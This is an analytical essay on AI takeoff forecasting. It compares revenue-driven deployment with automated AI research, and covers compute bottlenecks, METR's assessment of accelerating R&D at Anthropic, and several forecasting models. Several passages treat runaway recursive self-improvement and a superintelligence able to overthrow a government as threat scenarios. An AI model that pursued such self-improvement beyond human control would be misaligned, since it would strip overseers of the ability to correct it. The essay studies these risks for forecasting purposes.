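Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of past growth in American labor productivity (output per hour worked), which rose about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, research by private companies accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 points for public research, which brings the total to about 20% of productivity growth. Extra machines and buildings account for roughly half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

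They then compare what more labor and more research would add to output. In the United States, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, and they estimate that 1% more research raises it by around a fifth as much. At those rates, ten times as much labor would quadruple output, while ten times as much research would raise it by about a third. Even if research accounted for all technological progress, as some economists assume, ten times as much research would only double output.

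The economy also spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labor as on research labor, so AI that does ordinary work has a much larger market. A company that makes a discovery usually keeps only part of the value, because others learn from it. Erdil and Barnett conclude that most AI systems will earn their revenue outside research.

However, their figures favor ordinary work only if AI labor is plentiful. Suppose AI could do work worth 5% of the national wage bill. Spread across ordinary jobs, it would raise output by about 3%. If all of it went into research instead, it would double the research workforce and raise output by about 9%, provided laboratories and equipment kept up. That gain would take years, and most of it would go to companies other than the one that did the research. But an AI lab can use a discovery in its own next model before its rivals learn of it, so it has a stronger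 reason than most companies to put scarce AI labor into research.

Another objection is that AI's strategic effects can be out of proportion to its economic value. A country that used AI to speed up research on weapons, cyberattacks and chips could gain a great deal of power before its national output changed much. Erdil and Barnett's argument is about output, so it doesn't really answer this objection. Someone can accept their accounting and still think that research automation will decide which companies or countries come out ahead.

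### Which work AI learns first

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They judged that AI could do six of the 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The remaining tasks included handling tissue samples and directing long studies. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many jobs that are more routine before it can do all of a medical scientist's work.

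Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI research needs no laboratory bench. AI researchers are also very well paid, so automating some of their work would be worthwhile even if the AI were expensive to run. Few regulations restrict who may do AI research, and the labs have years of their own records to train on. Mistakes also do less harm than in surgery, where nearly every operation has to go right, because a researcher can try ten ideas and discard nine.

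Experience in 2026 supports the critics' view of the order of events. AI improved much faster at coding than at many less specialized jobs. Coding is unusually easy to train for because software can check code automatically. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI system has managed since the spring. The system hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that cannot cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

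AI research also includes vague and unpredictable work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each by how far AI has automated it. Many forecasts rely on benchmarks that cover work such as adapting a small model but miss work such as running five projects at once with no clear measure of success. AI research could therefore speed up early and still take a long time to automate completely.

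### The condition for a runaway

The strongest argument for research automation is based on a feedback loop that doesn't require customers. Suppose a lab has a fixed stock of chips and uses some of them to run AI researchers. If those researchers find a way to run AI with half as much compute, the lab can run twice as many of them on the same chips. The larger team then looks for the next improvement. This loop is called a software intelligence explosion, or a "software-only singularity" in Erdil and Barnett's terms. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth analyzed it in 2025 for the research group Forethought.

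The loop speeds up only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. This isn't guaranteed, because ideas get harder to find. The table shows what happens next if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and extra researchers never duplicate one another's work.

| Effect of doubling research effort | Time for each further doubling of efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|
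| Efficiency rises 1.4-fold | Twice as long as the last | Progress fades |
| Efficiency doubles | One year every time | Steady growth |
| Efficiency quadruples | 71% as long as the last | Runaway |

In the bottom row, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about three and a half years. Real software can only improve so far, so the acceleration would end at some point, but it might first produce progress that would ordinarily take many years.

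Erdil and Barnett accept that such a runaway is about as likely as not if research depends only on researchers' effort. They mainly object that research also depends on experiments.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

A fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments, however many AI researchers there are. Erdil and Barnett point out that, of the fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They also note that decades of better programming tools never caused an explosion of research. Wiblin gives an extreme example. An AI researcher told him that some PhD work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Even so, progress over that decade stayed roughly constant.

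How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. No good estimate exists for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrow one of 0.7, which economists measured between workers and machines in American manufacturing. The standard formula gives the speed of research, R, from research labor, L, and experimental compute, K:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

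All three quantities start at 1, and the halves mean labor and compute matter equally at first. With an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is –0.43. In the table, compute stays fixed while labor increases.

| Research labor | Speed at an elasticity of 0.7 | Speed at 0.9 | Speed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.9× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.7× | 7.5× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 4.5× | 17× | 32× |
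| Unlimited | 5× | 512× | No limit |

At 0.7, even an infinite number of AI researchers could make research only five times as fast, and progress would stop accelerating well before research reached that speed. Suppose each doubling of total research effort, counting both labor and experiments, eventually made software eight times as efficient, which is a generous figure. Progress would then accelerate only until efficiency had risen about fivefold. After that, each doubling of the AI workforce would add too little to research to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Erdil and Barnett similarly say that an explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

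But the result is very sensitive to the elasticity. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from fivefold to 512-fold, and a study of factories is little help in determining which value applies to AI research. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is weak and that the true elasticity could be 1 or higher. They still think the experience of other industries makes a runaway unlikely.

Supporters of the software explosion, Davidson among them, also argue that better software would let labs run more experiments on the same hardware. If it halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that level. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of AI researchers, and compute would limit progress less. This argument holds for small tests but is weaker for ideas that a lab has to test near full size, because labs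 use much of each efficiency gain to build stronger models instead of cheaper ones. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the most important advances gave larger gains at larger scale, which suggests that full-size tests matter a great deal.

AI might also choose better experiments and so learn more from the same chips.

### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this directly with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did all the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent, and the paper compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

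The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it needed less than half the compute to reach the same result. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

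If this gain carried over to research inside a lab, it would act like 2.3 times as much experimental compute and raise the ceiling in the 0.7 column from about fivefold to nearly twelvefold. Further doublings would keep raising the ceiling, so better judgment about experiments could weaken the compute bottleneck even if the elasticity is as low as Erdil and Barnett suppose.

The models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 15 months relative to the experts' results, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have become very quick at matching what a good human can achieve in 40 hours, but progress beyond that level has been slower. A frontier lab needs better results than anyone has achieved before, so the slower trend may be more relevant.

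Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for ideas with a component absent from the research literature, and found none. The human experts produced none either, so the result is better explained by the shortness of the tasks than by a special weakness of AI. A better reason for caution is that every task came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they retested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from random variation.

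### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up a lab. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions.

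The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

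Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how much progress came from research automation. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2 and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, then it contributes 0.8, or 40% of current progress. The other 60% would have happened anyway, from more compute, more staff and ordinary research. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for the new pace, the share from AI assistance falls to 23%. So even on METR's central estimate, most of Anthropic's progress did not come from research automation. Nearly all of it could still slow down if the money for chips ran out,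 because AI researchers also need chips to run experiments.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says it saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

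The results for unreleased models that METR saw in the autumn make a lasting acceleration more likely than Wiblin's cautious reading in July suggested. He noted that Anthropic's scores had jumped with a model called Mythos Preview and then seemed to return to their old trend, and he suggested that Mythos was simply much larger than earlier models.

Anthropic has set a formal threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its stock market prospectus, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. It judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

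### How much faster the researchers must be

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Suppose that half of past progress came from adding compute and half from better software. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Software progress depends on labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, tripling the speed of research with the same experimental compute takes nine times as much labor. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

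Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and other evidence suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that, if the new code is as good as the old, this increase implies coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Greenblatt doubted even a fourfold gain earlier in the year, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

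Cotra's calculation can also test the bottleneck argument. With an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as much research labor would make software progress 2.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.7 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast. METR's confidence interval includes both overall speeds, so the acceleration so far fits Erdil and Barnett's bottleneck about as well as it fits no bottleneck. The gap between the two predictions would widen as AI labor increased. With an elasticity of 0.7 and no better judgment about experiments, even unlimited AI labor could make overall progress only about three times as fast as before. If Anthropic's progress rose well above that without extra compute, 0.7 would look too low.

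METR's findings count against Erdil and Barnett's expected order of events, because AI sped up AI research considerably before it had taken over a large part of the ordinary workforce. But Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year throughout, so the findings cannot show what AI researchers would achieve on a fixed stock of chips, the situation that a software intelligence explosion requires.

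### How each engine helps the other

Broad deployment and research automation already share a product, since a lab's own researchers use the coding agents it sells. Research automation also makes a lab's spending on compute more useful. In the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.7, doubling experimental compute speeds up research by 38% when only the original researchers use it. Once AI has multiplied research labor a hundredfold, the same doubling speeds up research by 82%, because the AI researchers have far more ideas than they can test. So if Erdil and Barnett are right about the bottleneck, a lab that automates its research needs the revenue loop more than before. Wiblin thinks Anthropic regards compute as a much more important input to its research than staff.

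Research automation helps deployment in turn. Faster research brings better models to market sooner and lowers the cost of running them, and both increase the profit a lab can reinvest. Investors may also pay more for a lab that makes more research progress with each chip.

In the short run, however, broad deployment and research automation compete for chips. An AI system doing research uses hardware that could otherwise serve a paying customer or run an experiment. A lab that gives too much compute to research loses sales, but if it gives too much to customers, it may fall behind and lose them later. When chips are scarce, a lab can therefore measure the cost of research automation in the revenue it gives up.

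Research automation can also take effect faster than the revenue loop. A lab can put a software improvement to use within days, while money from a sale may take two years to become a working data center. A burst of research automation could therefore change the pace of progress before the revenue loop responded. The result after that depends on how strong the bottleneck is. If it is weak, software might improve a hundredfold before new chips mattered. If it is strong, labs would soon have to wait for new hardware, and the growth of hardware depends on the physical economy. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI could speed up their production, but Erdil and Barnett argue that it would have to work throughout the chip industry and its suppliers, which would itself be a form of broad deployment.

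### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that software improvements alone will lead to runaway AI progress. In a November discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, he put the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes this as their main disagreement. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects most of AI's remaining weaknesses to disappear quickly after that. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040.

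Their views are closer than those dates suggest. Erdil thinks a runaway is likely enough to plan for, and both men told Patel that society needs a serious plan in either case. Erdil's doubts are compatible with progress that is very fast by ordinary standards, since the revenue loop could continue for years without a runaway.

Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI's limited ability to learn on the job makes it less useful. He still thinks this is a real weakness, and that it is wrong to assume a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work.

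Cotra calls the METR assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She offers a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration keeps compounding and leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly because he had expected a similar result.

Christiano has moved far from the gradual takeoff he predicted in 2018. According to Patel's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year unless the labs slow down. If it arrived by the end of 2027 and transformed the economy at once, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of world output that he had predicted would come first, and his own test would favor the fast takeoff he had argued against.

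## How much weight forecasting models give each engine

Kokotajlo's forecast that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027 comes partly from a model in which the labs' compute for each year is set in advance. However successful AI is in that model, its sales never pay for more chips. GATE includes a planner who invests more when it expects higher returns from AI, but its AI never does any research. A forecast can therefore favor one engine simply because the model leaves the other out.

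Five models cover the main combinations. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) included both engines, and Epoch AI released GATE in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, focus on automating AI research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, models automation across the whole economy.

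| Model | Investment in compute | AI labor in research | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Responds: it speeds up once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks | Speeds up research on software and chips | AI able to do all cognitive tasks around 2040, about three years after it can do 20% |
| GATE, 2025 | Responds: a planner chooses it, foreseeing AI's benefits | No separate effect; only money speeds up research | Human-level AI in 2034, with very fast economic growth well before that |
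| AI Futures Project, December 2025, with 2026 updates | Follows a fixed path | Speeds up coding, then the choice of experiments | AI able to replace a lab's programmers between late 2029 and 2032 (December 2025); AI able to replace its researchers in 2027 (November 2026) |
| METR, February 2026 | Follows a fixed path | Speeds up research, but people always keep some tasks | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
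| Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | No separate AI investment; new ideas improve machines in general | Machines gradually automate research | World-changing growth only after decades; American output 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration |

### Rising investment and research automation together

Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one. According to the slides in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, better AI shortens this time by attracting investment, making chips cheaper and speeding up software research. Davidson's model takes its approach to training requirements from Ajeya Cotra's earlier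 work and its economics from studies of automation, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. With all these effects included, Davidson expected the transition to take about three years, and AI well beyond human ability to follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

Investment in Davidson's model responds to AI's abilities but not to profit. Davidson assumes that once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, companies and governments will have noticed its potential and will increase their spending faster. He called the missing profit motive a significant weakness. If labs could not capture the value they created, they might never raise enough for training runs much above $5 billion. Epoch AI was already working on a model that would include the profit motive. The resulting model, GATE, does include it but leaves out the automated researchers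 in Davidson's model.

Davidson's date of 2040 now looks late. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The three-year transition has held up better. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year and covers the 10,000-fold gap in 3.3 years, even if neither trend accelerates.

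### Compute on a fixed path

The AI Futures Model divides the automation of AI research into three stages. AI first takes over a lab's coding, then matches the best human researchers in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human help. Faster coding helps less and less, because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then keeps accelerating if research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Superintelligence arrives within months in some simulated runs, while in others progress slows and the lab has to wait for more chips.

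The revenue loop could shorten that wait, but the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, corrects for this by judgment. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of AI automating coding, and Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly to allow for automated industry. He raised the chance of superintelligence within one year only from 26% to 30%. Both adjustments are guesses, but it makes sense that the three-year one is larger, since a large data center takes about two years to build.

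METR's model is much simpler, with eight parameters instead of 33. Its main equation describes how fast software efficiency, S, improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so they can put twice as much effort into each remaining task when f is 50%, and a hundred times as much when f is 99%.

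Compute counts for far more than labor in this equation. At the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ is about 0.69. At those values, raising f from 50% to 99% multiplies research output by 2.3. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which multiplies research output by 1.9 each year and by about seven over three years. Extra compute also raises f, because more capable AI can do more of the research. Most of the acceleration in this model of research automation therefore comes from additional chips, and depends on funding to buy them.

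If chips kept improving by 45% a year and the whole industry followed METR's path, spending would have to rise nearly 80% a year. At that rate, spending by nine large cloud companies would grow from $957 billion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $3.1 trillion in 2028. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is not far below this path, at a little over $1.5 trillion, but investors would be unlikely to double that in 2028 without much higher AI revenue. The forecast for 2032 therefore depends on the revenue loop, or investors' patience, lasting several more years.

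The AI Futures Model has a similar dependence. Brendan Halstead, who joined its forecasters in August 2026, noted that nobody had updated its compute path since December, although he now expected more capital expenditure. The model's projected chip supply therefore did not reflect the boom of 2026.

### Why GATE cannot produce a software explosion

In GATE, too, more compute always costs money, but the planner also has to pay for every improvement in software. Improving software 100-fold in a year would require 6.6 times the starting growth rate. With GATE's exponent of 0.14, that would take about 700,000 times the initial research budget of $5 billion (6.6 to the power 1/0.14), or $3.5 quadrillion a year, more than 30 times today's world output.

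Even an economy of that size would have to keep growing, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Under the more favorable of Epoch AI's two published settings, the research budget would have to rise 40-fold during the year to keep software improving at that pace. Research spending cannot exceed world output, so output would soon have to grow about 40-fold a year too. Potlogea and Ho put the required economic growth above 1,000% a year, and therefore treat a software intelligence explosion as impossible in the model.

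The impossibility comes from GATE's model of research, which leaves out AI researchers running on chips that a lab already owns. The AI Futures Project describes GATE as modeling research automation the same way Davidson's model does, but Davidson's model includes these AI researchers.

The cost of improving software also depends heavily on a rough estimate of how much larger budgets drive up the price of research. If they didn't drive it up at all, the exponent would be 0.4, and improving software 100-fold in a year would at first take about 110 times the starting budget, or $550 billion a year, instead of $3.5 quadrillion. GATE's planner could easily afford that. The cost would still climb to around $22 trillion a year as ideas got harder to find, and GATE's ceiling on software would slow progress further. Hiring many researchers is expensive because there are few of them, and AI researchers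 that a lab can copy would remove much of that scarcity.

METR's model also excludes a runaway, but for different reasons. In the model, AI never does the last few research tasks and never becomes better than people at choosing experiments, so growth cannot keep speeding up unless the growth of human labor or compute does too. METR calls several of its assumptions deliberately conservative and does not try to forecast what happens after AI matches the best researchers. The AI Futures Model includes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, and produces runaways in some runs. None of these results is evidence about whether a runaway is possible. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much progress an extra unit of AI labor adds when compute stays fixed.

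### The same bottleneck, opposite forecasts

Jones and Tonetti's model lets machines automate research as well as ordinary work, yet it forecasts the slowest acceleration of all. This is because it includes the same kind of bottleneck between tasks as GATE, with some tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", holding back output.

They first measured how automation had affected past growth. In the United States, machines have improved at their tasks at least five percentage points a year faster than people have, even after counting other sources of productivity growth as human improvement. The gains came from businesses moving more tasks to machines. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, almost none of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have happened, even with better machines for the tasks already automated.

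Jones and Tonetti then extended the model into the future. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. The 4% builds up over 20 years, so growth in that period is only about 0.2 percentage points a year faster. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year, but the acceleration takes most of the century.

The model was run with three different endings. In one, machines take over everything and output becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The third falls between these two. Output over the next 75 years is nearly the same in all three, so the question of whether some tasks will always need people, which economists and AI researchers often argue about, hardly matters in this model for anyone now working.

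GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 differs from Jones and Tonetti's mainly because it assumes faster automation. In GATE, the speed of automation depends on training compute, and the planner can spend trillions on chips. Jones and Tonetti fit the speed to the history of tractors, industrial robots and office software, so their forecast will be too low if AI spreads to new tasks much faster than those technologies did. GATE's faster automation is hardly better supported, because it depends on a guess about how much training compute it would take to automate every task.

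The historical estimate is also uncertain, because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about what share of tasks each industry had automated at different times. Jones and Tonetti call this the weakest part of their results so far and warn that the numbers will probably change. Their broader point still holds, that a large speedup in some tasks can have a small effect on output for a long time. This also applies to the revenue loop, because customers will pay less for faster work if something else still delays them.

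### An acceleration the model did not expect

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). These dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

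METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, estimating that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

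The forecasters then kept only the simulated runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for AI that could replace all of a lab's human researchers was February 2027. The median was later when they also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

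A model that gave the observed result a chance of under 4% is a shaky basis for a new forecast. Filtering its runs to match that result leaves only the most extreme ones, which earlier data had done little to test. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and could not reach a firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2. Still, anyone who forecasts slower progress now has to explain why METR's evidence is wrong or why the acceleration will stop.

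The finding is also hard to reconcile with METR's own simpler model. With that model's mid-range values and compute growing as before, AI would have to multiply research labor about 35-fold to produce a 1.7-fold acceleration, which would mean it was already doing 97% of research tasks. If AI has instead multiplied labor twelvefold, as Anthropic's staff informally report, α has to be about 0.30, near the top of METR's range. Labor may therefore matter more, relative to compute, than METR assumed in February. Better choices of experiments, which the model leaves out, could also explain the difference.

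The missing revenue loop matters less for a forecast as near as 2027, because lenders have already committed money for chips arriving that year and most data centers opening then are already under construction. A forecast for 2032 depends much more on what customers pay between now and then.

### Forecasting from revenue

Some forecasters use revenue to measure how close AI is to doing most work. The simplest method is to extrapolate AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project projected that AI revenue would grow 4.1-fold annually from about $20 billion a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At the same growth rate, the $118 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in autumn 2026 would reach $100 trillion in August 2031.

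That small change makes the method look more reliable than it is. The date moves to the start of 2033 if revenue triples each year, to 2036 if it doubles, and to 2043 if it grows by 50%. The AI Futures Project gives the method some weight, but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would show that AI could do nearly all human work. You and Bye, who made a similar calculation, call it very naive.

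In August 2026, the AI Futures Project linked revenue to capability instead of the calendar. So far, the leading lab's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. As a formula, this is

R = R0 × 10^(ΔE / 15)

where R0 is revenue now and ΔE is the rise in the index. The forecasters guess how much the leading lab will be earning when AI can replace its programmers. The formula converts that into a level of capability, and the rest of the model estimates when AI will reach it.

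Suppose the milestone comes when the leading lab earns $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter, so it would have to rise 15-fold, which corresponds to about 17.5 points. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, that would take 14 months. If the milestone required $10 trillion instead, it would take another year. Unlike a plain revenue trend, a forecast linked to capability can adjust the date if data center construction slows or AI speeds up research.

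Revenue still doesn't fund chip purchases in this model and only helps to locate the milestone. The formula also assumes that revenue will keep rising by the same proportion with each point, and it ignores other causes of revenue growth, such as a lab giving customers a larger share of its compute or earning a higher margin. The AI Futures Project tries to allow for these gaps by assuming that revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year, rather than at Anthropic's past rate of tenfold.

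The largest error would come from sales spreading without any improvement in the models. Suppose half of past growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from new customers finding uses for existing models. Fifteen more points of capability alone would then raise revenue only 3.2-fold. If that source of growth ended tomorrow and the $1 trillion guess was right, AI would need 35 more points to reach the milestone, which would take 28 months instead of 14. In the extreme case, capabilities could stop improving while sales kept rising for years, and a simple extrapolation of revenue would wrongly show automation getting closer.

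One commenter on the AI Futures Project's update trusted revenue least of the forecasting methods, because companies' trial projects and suppliers' financing could keep sales rising while capability stood still. The financing concern is weaker, since most of the labs' revenue comes from outside customers. Another commenter described the opposite error. If several labs offer equally good models, competition could hold revenue down while capability rises, and the forecast would predict advances too late.

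The formula's tenfold growth for every 15 points is about 17% per point. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that is just enough for e, the response of revenue to compute, to reach the revenue loop's threshold of 1. But the formula attributes every new customer to better models, including those who would have arrived anyway, so the true value of e through better models is probably lower.

The AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers. Kokotajlo's August estimates put uplift at 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and assumed that AI could replace programmers at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, so uplift would reach 20 after 21 months, in May 2028. The starting value is uncertain, since a METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's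 staff reported 4.

In the full model, uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons all gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as a modestly encouraging sign. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because all three methods use the same compute path and the same equations for research, and each requires a guess about the level at which AI could replace programmers.

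The methods' results diverged within a few months. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to just below the range the AI Futures Project had assumed, around the time METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster. Much of METR's evidence came from models that customers could not yet buy. Anthropic later decided to hold back general release of new frontier models, which makes its revenue a worse guide to what its AI can do.
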